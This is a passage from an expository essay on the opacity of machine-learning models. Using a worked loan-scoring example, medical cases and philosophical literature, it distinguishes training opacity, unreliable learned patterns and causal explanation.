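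The word "actually" in the ruling is the difficult one for the company with the network. The company can easily fit a short linear formula around CK's case, but that formula may describe a procedure the network doesn't use. The judges could forbid companies from using complexity as an excuse, but they couldn't guarantee that a short and accurate explanation exists.

The two courts applied different law. The European right concerns decisions that machines make alone, whereas a human judge sentenced Loomis and later said the sentence would have been the same without the scores. Still, the courts treated the same kind of secret very differently. Northpointe kept the weights to itself in Wisconsin, while the European ruling lets somebody independent of a company examine whatever that company wants to withhold.

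### Choices that nobody recorded

Suppose a court opens the lender's safe and finds the numbers 0.27, 0.10 and −0.10. The applicant now knows the entire trained model but still doesn't know what it predicts. The old records gave every borrower who "defaulted" a label of 1, but the staff might have counted people as defaulters only if they never repaid, or as soon as one instalment was a week late. With different sets of old loans, both definitions could have led to the same three numbers. The applicant's 0.37 could therefore mean a 37% chance of never repaying or a 37% chance of being a week late with an instalment.

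You also can't tell from the formula which records the staff used. If they used only loans that the lender had granted, they had no direct evidence about the people it had turned away, who may be different. The reason for the cut-off isn't in the formula either. A lender that earns $3 on each good loan and loses $7 on each bad one expects to make 3(1 − p) − 7p, or 3 − 10p, so it should lend only when p is below 0.30. The managers may have done this calculation, or they may have liked round numbers. They may also have considered how a refusal affects the applicant, which the calculation leaves out.

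Ratti and Mark Graves, writing about medical AI, call for opening another black box, the process of building the model. They start from a 2019 proposal by the US Food and Drug Administration that makers of medical software should follow "good machine learning practices", which it left largely unspecified. Ratti and Graves divide the work into six stages, from choosing the problem, through acquiring and preparing data, developing the model and validating it, to deploying and monitoring it. They want developers to document their important technical choices at each stage and give reasons for them.

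The developers' reasons matter because the data don't determine their choices. A hospital's developers may throw out badly scanned records to improve the quality of their data, and so lose the records of most patients from poorer districts. They may tune a test to miss as few cases as possible, which makes sense for a contagious disease that doctors can treat early. Or they may tune it to raise as few false alarms as possible, which makes sense for a harmless condition with expensive follow-up. Someone who sees only the finished model can't tell whether a setting in the learning algorithm was chosen after long experiment or was just the software's default.

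Ratti and Graves's main example is a model that ranked pneumonia patients by their risk of dying and put patients with asthma near the bottom. Hospitals treat asthmatics with pneumonia more aggressively, so fewer of them had died. The records showed the risk under normal care, but the model was meant to help decide who needed care. Ratti and Graves say that one can find such a mistake only by documenting how developers built the system and why. This goes a little too far, since a doctor who saw a readable model subtract points for asthma would surely be suspicious. But the doctor would have to find out where the records came from to know what had gone wrong, and many bad choices have less conspicuous effects.

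This complaint is easy to confuse with secrecy, because the applicant gets no answer in either case. A developer who hides the definition of default can be made to reveal it, but one who never wrote it down can only try to remember it, and that knowledge can be lost. Mann and colleagues give the example of COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s that many businesses still depend on although the people who know it are retiring. The COBOL code survives, so someone with enough patience can work out what it does. It is much harder to work out from three numbers that somebody at a meeting decided to count a week late as a default.

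Ratti and Graves do not offer such records as a substitute for understanding the model, and they consider worries about opaque algorithms more than justified. They admit that their list of relevant values comes from professional experience. They also describe the work as if one person made all the decisions, but in a real project dozens of people might share those decisions, and each would know the reasons for only a few.

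### Training-opacity and the order of the data

Even perfect minutes of every meeting might not explain why training ended with one set of parameters and not another. This is the problem that Søgaard calls training-opacity. (Boge's how-opacity covers similar ground.)

According to Søgaard, this kind of opacity comes from learning in small batches whose order matters. A Naive Bayes classifier trained on reviews doesn't learn this way, because shuffling the reviews doesn't change its word counts. A neural network adjusts its parameters after each batch, and the size of each adjustment depends on the parameter values that earlier batches produced.

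For example, suppose the formula is p = c + km, where m is again the number of missed payments, and c and k both start at 0. After each record, the algorithm calculates the error (the label minus the prediction), then adds half the error to c and half the error multiplied by m to k. One borrower, Ann, missed one payment and defaulted, so her label is 1. The other, Bob, missed none and repaid, so his label is 0.

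| Order | After the first record | After the second record |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, then Bob | c = 0.50, k = 0.50 | c = 0.25, k = 0.50 |
| Bob, then Ann | c = 0, k = 0 | c = 0.50, k = 0.50 |

If Ann comes first, her record raises both parameters, and Bob's then halves c. If Bob comes first, the starting prediction of 0 is already right for him, so his record changes nothing. If training stops after these two records, a new applicant with no missed payments gets a score of 0.25 from the model that saw Ann first and 0.50 from the model that saw Bob first. With a cut-off of 0.30, the order of the two records determines whether this applicant gets a loan.

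Søgaard imagines a neural network that also has only two parameters and argues that it is still training-opaque. Training has adjusted each parameter in response to thousands or millions of records, some of them used several times, and developers either never store the order of the records or delete it when training is over. So a model can be small enough for anyone to read and still give no clue to how training produced its parameter values. Søgaard thinks large size is sufficient for inference-opacity, but training-opacity doesn't require it.

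He makes an exception for algorithms that reach the same result in any order. ID5R, a method for growing decision trees, takes examples one at a time but guarantees the same tree whatever their order. The calculation with Ann and Bob also belongs to this exception if training continues. Going through the two records repeatedly brings both versions towards c = 0 and k = 1, which fits Ann and Bob exactly, so the order stops mattering. Large networks have no such guarantee, because many different sets of weights may fit the data about equally well.

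Part of Søgaard's case rests on the missing record of the order, which developers could easily keep. They could then replay the training and watch every parameter change, but they couldn't take it all in. Søgaard estimates that a summary of the training of a model with n parameters on m batches has to cover at least m × n² interactions. With a million batches, that is four million interactions for two parameters and a million million million for a million parameters. He compares the task to asking how someone came to be the person they are now. Training-opacity therefore comes partly from missing records and partly from a history too long to follow. The second part resembles the opacity of large models after all, except that it depends on the length of the training as well as the size of the model.

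### Is some of it irreducible?

Stein and Raidl doubt that good records or patience would be enough. Their notion of learning opacity is broader than Søgaard's and covers any lack of understanding of how the weights behave during training, including why training is slow or fails to settle. They compare training to complex systems in nature, such as weather or populations of predators and prey, and find three properties common to both.

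One is sensitivity to starting values. Developers draw a network's first weights at random, and small changes to the distribution they draw from can have large effects. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, two networks started from bell-shaped distributions that differed in a single number, and one learned while the other never converged. In another, a similar change altered the error rate on new examples by up to 12 percentage points, nearly as much as the field gained on a famous image-recognition contest between 2012 and 2017.

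Feedback is the next property. The standard rule for changing a weight is:

new weight = old weight − ε × slope

Here ε is a small step size, and the slope measures how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The slope depends on all the other weights. In the calculation with Ann and Bob, the change to c depended on the prediction, which depended on k. Stein and Raidl argue that with billions of weights, this dependence makes it very hard to develop a useful theory of training. Researchers have to generalise from experiments instead. They may design experiments that favour the result they want, measure only performance or leave key concepts undefined, and some of their findings have failed to replicate.

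Training is also sensitive to the data and their order. In an early experiment, how well a network learned to classify shapes depended on whether and for how long it was trained on easy ones, such as squares and circles, before rectangles and ellipses were introduced. Stein and Raidl also describe an imperceptible change to a single training image that flipped the resulting model's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

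These properties are fundamental to how networks learn, so nobody can remove them without changing the learning. Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, and that the search for ways to reduce opacity "might be a pipe dream", except for building interpretable models from the start.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the properties, because people can understand a sensitive process very well. One of their own illustrations is a rule from population biology in which each value determines the next:

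xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ)

If x starts at 0.51, it is about 0.53 after ten steps, but if it starts at 0.52, it ends up at 0.996. The rule nevertheless has an exact solution. If the starting value is sin²θ, the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ), so each step doubles the angle. The two starting angles are about 0.01 radians apart, and ten doublings multiply that gap by 1,024, to more than three full cycles of sin². The formula doesn't reduce the sensitivity, but it explains where it comes from. Nobody has a comparably simple formula for a large network, but the example shows that an essential property need not cause permanent ignorance.

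The evidence about starting values even points the other way. Researchers worked out why some strategies for drawing the starting weights fail. These strategies leave many neurons in a range where their output hardly changes, so the weights attached to those neurons hardly change either. The same researchers proposed better strategies, which engineers now use routinely. The addition network that Nanda and colleagues decoded has a similar history. It first memorised its examples and only much later, and rather suddenly, began to get new sums right. This is called grokking, which Stein and Raidl list among the puzzles of training. Once Nanda and colleagues knew that the finished network used rotations, they could see the rotations forming gradually in the weights well before the sudden improvement.

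Stein and Raidl also say that learning opacity is not a matter of cognitive limitation, but this conflicts with their own argument. Much of what they think researchers lack is pragmatic understanding, the ability to foresee roughly how training will go without doing the exact calculation. Only someone who can't do the calculation in their head needs that ability. The comparison with nature also fails in an important way, as they partly recognise. A developer with the code, the data and the settings has a complete description of the training and can repeat it, whereas a meteorologist can't measure the atmosphere exactly or repeat past weather.

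Their cautious "may" is still reasonable for the finest details. Perhaps the only answer to why one weight among billions ended at 0.0312 is the whole sequence of updates. For broader questions, such as whether training will settle, they call it promising to look for the right level of coarse description, and they leave open whether sensitivity to data really prevents general explanations.

### Does someone who knows the model need its history?

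Søgaard argues that how a network got its weights makes no difference, at least to inference-opacity, which concerns whether an expert can understand its outputs. Suppose one network reaches its final weights after long training, and another starts with exactly the same weights through a very lucky random draw, without seeing any data. The two compute the same function, so whatever an expert can say about why one turns an input into an output is equally true of the other.

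Some of the training history does not affect anything an applicant cares about. Suppose a network multiplies m by a and the result by b, and the total weight that best fits the data is 0.10. Training might end with a = 1 and b = 0.1, or with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, depending on where it started, but every applicant gets the same score either way.

The definition of default is different, because a user who knows the whole formula but not how the label was defined can't say what the score measures. The user could try to work it out by comparing scores with what borrowers did later, but that would take years, and the lender's staff could have explained it in one sentence. A regulator who has to approve a medical model needs the same sort of information, along with the reasons behind it, and has little use for a record of how the weights changed during training. If the software keeps learning after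 its release, though, the regulator's knowledge of the model goes out of date, so the regulator also needs to know how the model will change.

The order of the data can matter too, as it did for the applicant whose loan depended on whether Ann or Bob came first. Both finished models are readable. The one with c = 0.50 gives the applicant a score of 0.50 and a refusal, but the lender can't tell from reading it that a different order of the same records would have led to a loan. Most people would think that relevant to whether the refusal was fair. The lender can find it out by training the model another twenty times, shuffling the records each time, and counting how often the applicant is refused. This doesn't require understanding the training or keeping a log of it.

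## Unreliable patterns: when the doubt is about what was learned

Suppose the lender's old loans date from a time when 90% of its borrowers had a landline. Among borrowers with one missed payment, 27% of those with a landline defaulted and 37% of those without one, as the formula predicts. Since then most people have given up their landlines, including the settled households that used to have them. Suppose also that having a landline is now unrelated to default, and that borrowers are otherwise the same as before. The risk after one missed payment is then the old average across both groups, 0.9 × 0.27 + 0.1 × 0.37 = 0.28. The formula still gives the refused applicant a risk of 0.37, but the true risk is below the cut-off of 0.30, so the applicant should have got the loan.

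The formula is still easy to read, but its landline term no longer matches how borrowers behave. People who call a model opaque sometimes mean that they don't know whether the pattern it relies on, which held in its training data, also holds for the cases they want to use it on. Studying the formula more closely can't settle that, because the answer depends on how borrowers behave.

### What a test on held-back records can promise

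The lender's staff did test the formula on records they had held back. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, explain what such a test establishes. If the staff never looked at those records while choosing the formula, the share it gets right is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off the estimate is likely to be. For N records, the chance of an error of ε or more is at most

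2e^(−2Nε²)

With 10,000 records and an ε of 0.02, this comes to 2e^(−8), or about 0.0007. So before the staff draw the records, the chance that the estimate will be off by two percentage points or more is less than one in a thousand. The expression doesn't include the number of parameters, so the staff could get the same guarantee for a network that nobody can read.

The guarantee has a condition, which is that future applicants come from the same population as the records. All the held-back records date from the landline years, so the formula passes the test and then fails on today's applicants. Grote and colleagues describe several ways in which the condition can break down:

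- The world changes. When the virus that causes COVID-19 mutated, many of the early symptoms stopped being good signs of infection.
- People react to the model. If word got around that the lender favours landlines, applicants would install them.
- Somebody deliberately makes tiny changes to an input, too small for a person to notice, that cause a gross error.
- The model has learned a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but not in other settings.

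The wolf classifier that relied on snow had learned a shortcut. Grote and colleagues give another example, a model that diagnoses disease from notes in the margins of medical images. Suppose staff at one hospital write a note on 90% of the scans that show a disease and on 10% of the others. A model that checks only for a note will be right 90% of the time at that hospital, on both training and held-back scans. At a hospital where nobody writes on scans, it will miss every case. Unlike the landline, which was once a real, if indirect, sign of a settled household, the note was never a sign of anything in the patient's body. Developers who look only at accuracy can't tell a shortcut from a good feature.

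Often they can't tell them apart by looking at the feature either. Grote and colleagues point out that people who know little about the causes at work may be unable to say whether relying on a given pattern makes a model more or less robust. A pattern can be stable without being causal, so looking for causes is not the only way to decide. Testing is even harder with large language models, because if developers have trained a model on practically the whole internet, it is unclear which data would count as unseen.

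### The asthma rule

The pneumonia model that Ratti and Graves discuss is probably the best-known example of a dangerous pattern. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers found it. In the mid-1990s, a large project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions. A less accurate system, whose rules people could read, learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

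The rule was true of the records because asthmatics had received more aggressive treatment, usually in intensive care, which kept their death rate down. If doctors had used the rule to decide whom to admit, they would have withheld the treatment that made it true. A test on patients held back from training would not have exposed the problem, because the asthmatics among them had also received intensive care.

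The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have dealt with it, for example by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they had no good way to find out what else was wrong with them. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The project instead chose logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum like the lender's into a probability. It too had learned that asthma lowers the risk, but the researchers could see that weight and change it.

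Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. They trained a model of this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here p is the probability of death, b is a constant and each x is a fact about the patient, such as age or temperature. Each f is a curve learned for one fact or a surface learned for a pair of facts. The model has 46 terms for single facts and 10 for pairs, and a doctor can look at each one as a graph.

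Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. Their model reached 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is hard to read. At least on these data, they got a readable model without giving up accuracy.

Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and the graph made this easy to see and correct. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a patient's other terms add up to −2.2, which is a risk of 10%. If asthma contributes −0.3, the total is −2.5 and the risk falls to about 8%. If a doctor redraws the graph so that asthma contributes +0.3, the total becomes −1.9 and the risk rises to about 13%.

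Other graphs looked wrong. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape, which led them to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Apparently somebody had entered every normal rate as zero.

Readability helped people detect these problems, but it didn't prevent them. The rule-based system, the logistic regression and the 2015 model were all readable, and all learned the asthma pattern. People noticed it because it contradicted what doctors know about asthma. A misleading pattern that fits people's expectations is much harder to catch. A banker in the landline years, for example, would have found nothing odd in the lender's formula. The 1990s project missed the patterns for lung disease and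 chest pain even though its models were readable.

People can also check a particular suspicion without a readable model. The researchers could have given a neural network the same patient's data twice, once with asthma and once without, and compared the two scores. The advantage of a readable model is that people can come across problems they hadn't thought to test for, and that advantage decided the matter in the 1990s.

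### Link uncertainty

If an unreadable model can have the same fault as a readable one, perhaps people who use models to understand the world should worry less about reading them. Sullivan argues for this in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, claiming that the main obstacle to understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is about. This is a reply to the many philosophers who think that simple models give more understanding than complex ones, and that scientists must understand a model before they can use it to understand anything else.

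Her argument starts with a simple model. The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether neighbourhoods could become segregated through individual preferences alone, without racist institutions. He placed two types of coin on a board, leaving some squares empty. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours were of the other type, it moved to the nearest empty square. After enough moves the board was segregated, although no coin had to be in a local majority to stay put.

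The model shows that they could. One can learn this from it without knowing the order in which the coins moved, or whether Schelling used a computer or a chessboard. But the model can't show that real neighbourhoods became segregated in this way. That takes evidence about why people actually move, and researchers found some limited evidence only many years later. The model hadn't changed, but in Sullivan's view the evidence turned a possible explanation of segregation into something closer to an actual one.

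Sullivan accepts that some knowledge of a model is necessary. If people knew only that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out, they would learn nothing about preferences. She argues that deep neural networks aren't hidden to that degree. Their developers know how they trained and tested them, and can find out roughly which inputs matter. She then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque:

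- One learned to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer, so link uncertainty is low, at least for the white patients who made up most of the training data.
- Deep patient, the network that predicts diseases from medical records, is in the middle. Its developers trained it on about 700,000 patients and tested it on 78 conditions. It had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. The developers' guess was that doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test distinguishes nobody. Sullivan concludes that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.
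- The last was trained on dating-site photographs of white Americans to tell gay people from straight people. Given five photographs of each person, it picked the gay one out of a pair 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But by their own account the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones. Link uncertainty is very high.

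According to Sullivan, the networks differ in how much they help people understand. Link uncertainty can explain this difference, but opacity can't, because the networks are equally opaque.

Sullivan considers the worry that the outside evidence does all the explaining and the model adds nothing. She replies that Schelling's model remains useful once the evidence is in, because it still explains why a population with those preferences is likely to become segregated. This reply works well for Schelling's model, whose mechanism anyone can state, but it is less convincing for the melanoma network. Doctors knew that appearance matters before anyone built the network. Sullivan says that it could discover new visual patterns. But to learn one from it, doctors would have to identify the pattern, which requires knowing something about how the network classifies moles.

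The comparison of the three networks has a related weakness. Dermatologists' knowledge is evidence that the appearance of moles indicates cancer, but not that this network relies on their appearance. It could be relying on something like the notes in the margins of scans. People need to know which features a model uses before they can say what links those features to the world. The case against the dating-site network depends on such knowledge, because people had to find out that it was using grooming. So the three networks may not be equally opaque in the respect that matters here. Sullivan's argument shows that detailed knowledge of the weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a disease, but not that people can do without knowing what a network relies on.

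Doboszewski and Elder have a different reservation, which is that Sullivan treats models as representations of something in the world, while some algorithms are better seen as tools for drawing inferences. A program that turns radio signals into a picture of a black hole is not a theory of the black hole, so asking what links the program to the black hole may be the wrong way to assess it.

### Internal and external opacity

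Sullivan's later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, also considers knowledge of the model, and divides the problem of opacity in two. Both parts concern counterfactual statements, such as "if this dark patch had not been there, the mole would not have been a melanoma". The internal problem is to verify that such a statement is faithful to how the model classifies moles. The external problem is to verify that it is true of moles, which amounts to reducing link uncertainty.

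The lender's formula has only the external problem. Anyone can see from the formula that a landline would have lowered the applicant's score by 0.10, but not whether people with landlines still default less often. A network whose reliance on landlines was hidden would have both problems. Its owner might not know that landlines affected the score, and so would have no reason to ask whether they still predict default.

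The external problem can begin with the data. Sullivan discusses a study of racial bias in American traffic stops. The records gave each driver's race as the police officer perceived it. The researchers suggested that someone else could judge race from the driver's licence photograph, or that drivers could report their own. These methods could give different answers about whether the police are biased, and inspecting a model trained on the records would not reveal which answer is right.

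Sullivan also argues that the problem of opacity depends on what is at stake. People have long used claims about faces and character to justify racism and eugenics, and gay people suffer discrimination in much of the world. Accepting a false theory about faces and sexual orientation could therefore do great harm. Sullivan thinks scientists should demand stronger evidence for such a theory, both about how the network works and about whether the patterns it finds are real. A network that reads handwritten digits doesn't need such thorough checks.

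Higher stakes are a good reason to ask for more evidence before accepting a model, but they don't change how much people already know about it. If the lender used its formula to decide who gets a free calendar instead of who gets a loan, its staff would know no more about landlines, but they would have less reason to care. A person who calls the loan model opaque and the calendar model acceptable is judging both knowledge and consequences, and should say so.

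Facchini and Termine use the similar term link opacity for something slightly different. A system is link-opaque when it conveys too little information about what is relevant to explaining, predicting and controlling a phenomenon. They distinguish three forms, depending on whether the missing information is about causes, mechanisms or laws. For example, a biologist may want to know how a mutation leads to a disease. A decision tree that predicts the disease from the genome could be readable without revealing the mechanism, so the biologist would find it as opaque as a neural network.

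Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence about a model, whereas link opacity is a lack of content in it, and a model can have either without the other. Suppose the lender refits its formula every month and confirms each time that the pattern holds. It then has excellent evidence for its predictions, but the formula still contains nothing about why people default. Conversely, someone could write down a detailed mechanism for default without any evidence that it is right.

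Facchini and Termine blame link opacity on AI systems' inability to form hypotheses that go beyond the observed data. This fairly describes a model that only fits a function to records, but it is out of date as a claim about AI in general, since language models can propose causes and mechanisms that scientists can then test. Facchini and Termine also allow that limited access to a model's workings can cause link opacity, even though the two are logically independent. This fits the melanoma case, where doctors can't learn a new pattern from the network until somebody identifies it.

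### Trusting a method without looking inside

Most people who rely on a thermometer have never examined its insides, yet they seem justified in believing what it shows. Reliabilists explain this by holding that whether a belief is justified, or counts as knowledge, depends at least partly on the reliability of the process that produced it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reliabilist Epistemology*, 2008). *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people generally take this view of machine learning without realising it, which would explain why they use systems they can't see into.

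Computational reliabilism turns the idea into an explicit theory. Durán and Formanek developed it for computer simulations, and Durán's *Beyond Transparency* (2026) extends it to machine learning. A person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable system generated it. A system is reliable if its outputs would be correct most of the time over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet. This requires more than a good track record, though people often summarise the theory as trust in one.

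Nobody can observe such a tendency directly, so Durán lists indicators of it. Some are technical, such as low error rates and tests on unfamiliar data. Others concern the science behind the system, for instance whether experts helped design it and whether it incorporates accepted theories. The rest are social, and include other researchers' attempts to criticise and replicate the results. No single indicator is enough, and the importance of each varies from case to case.

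Durán uses a network built in 2016 to show why technical success is not enough. Two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, designed it to identify criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions, and reported an AUC of 0.954. This means that, given one random person from each group, the network would rank the two in the right order about 95% of the time, though Durán takes it to mean that the network classified about 95% of the faces correctly. To rule out overfitting, Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, roughly what tossing a coin would give.

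The retraining suggests that the two sets of photographs really differed in some way, but it isn't evidence that the difference had anything to do with crime. Durán objects that the network has no connection to what psychologists, sociologists and lawyers know about crime, which depends on what a society chooses to punish. He therefore considers it unreliable despite its accuracy. He adds that examining the network wouldn't have helped Wu and Zhang, since the functions that computed an output can't justify believing it. This goes too far, because an examination that found the network relying on the lighting or on people's collars would have given Wu and Zhang a good reason to disbelieve its outputs.

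A system may also be reliable in only one place. Durán mentions Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments. IBM had success with it in the United States, although reporters found many of the company's claims exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the judgement of local doctors.

Critics doubt that Durán's indicators can establish that a model is reliable. Grote and colleagues point out that a history of successful use and the trust of experts are good signs only in a field that has settled how to use such models. Judges and doctors still disagree about how far to rely on them, and introducing the models disrupts the standards they would otherwise follow. Computational reliabilism may therefore assume the knowledge it is supposed to provide.

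Alvarado's *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024) raises three further difficulties. One is how warrant passes from the indicators to the output, and which properties confer reliability at all. The lender, for example, may employ careful staff and keep excellent records, but it isn't obvious how their care justifies believing that this applicant has a 37% chance of defaulting.

Features inside an artefact may also be indispensable to its reliability. Imagine two models that gave the same score to every past borrower. One uses whether people have a landline and the other uses how long they have lived at their address, and in the old records the two always went together. The models have the same track record, but only one will fail when people give up their landlines. Durán can reply that the models differ in reliability, since he defines it as a tendency and not as a record. But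 then the lender has to look at what the models use to find out which one to trust. Some of Durán's own indicators require this too, because nobody can tell whether a system incorporates accepted theories without knowing something about what is in it.

Alvarado's remaining challenge concerns opacity related to errors. Durán acknowledges a problem of this kind, which Humphreys raised: some errors are too rare to affect the statistics but serious when they happen. A network that reads scans could be right 99.9% of the time and still miss every case of one rare cancer. The accuracy figure wouldn't reveal this, and doctors who couldn't tell what the network was looking for would have no warning about those patients.

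The landline case adds the practical problem of delay, because loans take months or years to go bad. If the lender knows that its formula uses landlines, a newspaper article about people giving them up is enough to warn it. If it has only a track record, it won't learn of the problem until it has wrongly refused a great many people, and perhaps not even then, because applicants who never got a loan can't show that they would have repaid it.

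Astronomers have a better way to check methods they can't follow. The Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes around the world, collects too little data to determine a single picture of a black hole, so astronomers fill the gaps with several imaging methods. For the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87, the methods agree on a ring but disagree about where its bright spots are. The astronomers trust the ring and treat the spots as artefacts. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers could trust an opaque machine-learning method in the same way, without explaining it, as long as other methods provide independent checks.

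They worry more about the data such a method would learn from. Physicists simulate the hot gas around black holes, and astronomers already train machine-learning models on the results. The telescope's team compared its simulations of the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy with eleven observed facts, such as the size of the source and how much it flickers. No simulation matched all eleven. Six seemed to at first, but each failed at least one test when the team ran it for longer. A network trained on these simulations would learn their mistakes, and making the network easier to interpret would not remove them.

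### A card anyone can read and a network nobody could

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a clinic might have given its staff a card telling them to isolate anyone who had a fever or had lost their sense of smell. This rule is about as transparent as a model can be. Suppose that 80% of infected patients had at least one of these symptoms at first, but only 30% did after the virus mutated. The staff would still understand the rule perfectly, but it would now miss 70% of infected patients instead of 20%.

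The network that learned to add numbers modulo 113 was the opposite. Nobody knew how it worked until Nanda and colleagues decoded it, but there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, so anyone could have checked its answer for every pair. If every answer was right, no doubt about its reliability would have remained, because there are no other inputs and arithmetic doesn't change.

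Few useful models are so easy to check. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is more typical. Nobody can follow its calculations in full or test it on every possible protein. According to Durán, it can predict structures with atomic accuracy even where scientists know of no similar structure. Biologists can check a prediction by measuring the protein in a laboratory, and each confirmed prediction gives them more reason to trust AlphaFold on similar proteins. Before relying on it for a very different sort of protein, they would be wise to measure a few.

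## Predictions without causes: two different complaints

A biologist who trusts every structure that AlphaFold predicts may still want to know why proteins fold into those shapes. In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge writes that experiments have established roughly 300,000 structures and AI has predicted over 200 million, but that the mechanisms of folding remain an open question. Critics often describe this sort of gap as prediction without causal explanation. A refused loan applicant could use the same words to complain that nobody will say what caused the score.

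The applicant wants a causal explanation of an output, meaning an account of what in the system or its input produced it. The biologist wants causal knowledge of the world, which means knowing what would happen to the thing predicted if somebody changed something, such as one link in the protein's chain.

Ray (2022), in *Two Types of Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, distinguishes two types of cause along similar lines. Some are in the features that a model uses to make its predictions. Others are in the world, and have enabled those features to predict anything. The lender's features are missed payments and landlines, and the causes in the world are whatever made people with landlines better borrowers. (This is slightly narrower than causal knowledge of the world. A banker may know from long experience that losing a job leads people to default, and have no idea why landlines predict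 it.)

People confuse the two partly because researchers use "explanation" for both. Boge and Mosig's *Put it to the Test* quotes Cynthia Rudin, who uses the word here to mean "how a model works, as opposed to an explanation of how the world works". It sets this beside Lipton's remark that the real goal might be to explore the structure of the data. Engineers face the same ambiguity. Some tools find which inputs are most informative about a predicted outcome. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues warn against assuming that these tools can also identify what a manager should change to alter the outcome.

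### What made the lender refuse

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, defines an AI system as opaque to a person to the extent that the person is "not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes". Here, X causally explains Y if changing X while leaving the other causes alone changes Y or the probability of Y. For example, a job applicant's weak references explain a rejection if better references would have made an offer more likely with the rest of the application unchanged. Grasping the explanation roughly means knowing what the causes were and how changes in them affect the outcome.

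People can have this knowledge without knowing how the system works inside. Vaassen compares it to understanding how to use a volume switch without knowing what connects the switch to the sound. The knowledge also comes in degrees, and people can have it before a decision is made. A student, for example, might ask what would count against an application next year. Vaassen is concerned about opacity because it hides how people could affect decisions. People who don't know what a college or an employer looks for can't plan their lives around it, even if the system that makes the decision is reliable and fair.

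Once the lender prints its formula on the letter, the refused applicant has everything this definition requires. They can work out the result for any application, so the output is fully explained. They also have an effective way to get the loan. They can't undo a missed payment, but they can improve their result by getting a telephone.

In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, Buijsman hesitates to say that a model's inputs cause its outputs, because philosophers usually class software as an abstract object. This doesn't affect the applicant much, because a physical computer ran the formula and produced the refusal, and Buijsman accepts that a model's outputs depend on its inputs in the way Vaassen's definition requires.

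### What a new telephone would change

The applicant also wanted to know whether getting a landline would make them less likely to default. Suppose that stable housing lowers the risk of default, and that it also makes a landline likelier, since few people install one in a room they may leave next month. The telephone itself has no effect on repayment. Here are some invented figures for 10,000 past borrowers with one missed payment, from the years when 90% of borrowers had a landline:

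| | Stable housing | Unstable housing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landline | 8,100 borrowers, 2,025 defaults | 900 borrowers, 405 defaults | 9,000 borrowers, 2,430 defaults (27%) |
| No landline | 400 borrowers, 100 defaults | 600 borrowers, 270 defaults | 1,000 borrowers, 370 defaults (37%) |

Whether or not they had a landline, 25% of borrowers in stable housing defaulted, and 45% of those in unstable housing did. But 90% of people with landlines were in stable housing, compared with 40% of people without, so the overall default rates were 27% with a landline and 37% without. The lender's formula has no term for housing, yet it predicts both overall rates exactly, and its pattern is perfectly reliable as long as nobody interferes with it.

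The refused applicant installs a landline and applies again. The score falls from 0.37 to 0.27 and the lender grants the loan. But the applicant still lives in the same place, so the real risk, as far as anyone can judge it from the lender's files, is still 0.37. If 1,000 such applicants did this, the lender would expect 270 defaults and get 370. If it earns $3 on each good loan and loses $7 on each bad one, it would lose $700 instead of making the $300 it expected.

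The lender mistakenly treats an intervention as an observation. Seeing that somebody has a landline gives the lender evidence about that person's housing, and therefore about their risk, but not if the person installed it just to pass the test. McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, gives an example of David Lewis's with the same structure. The bang and the muzzle flare of a gun occur together because both depend on the firing, but neither depends on the other, so hiding the flare would not make the gun any quieter.

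De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, summarise the standard way to calculate the effect of an intervention, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. One draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Here one arrow runs from housing to landline and another from housing to default. Then one deletes every arrow that points to the variable one intends to change, because its usual causes will no longer determine it. Pearl writes "do" for an intervention. Since 85% of the 10,000 borrowers were in stable housing, giving all of them a landline would lead to this rate of default:

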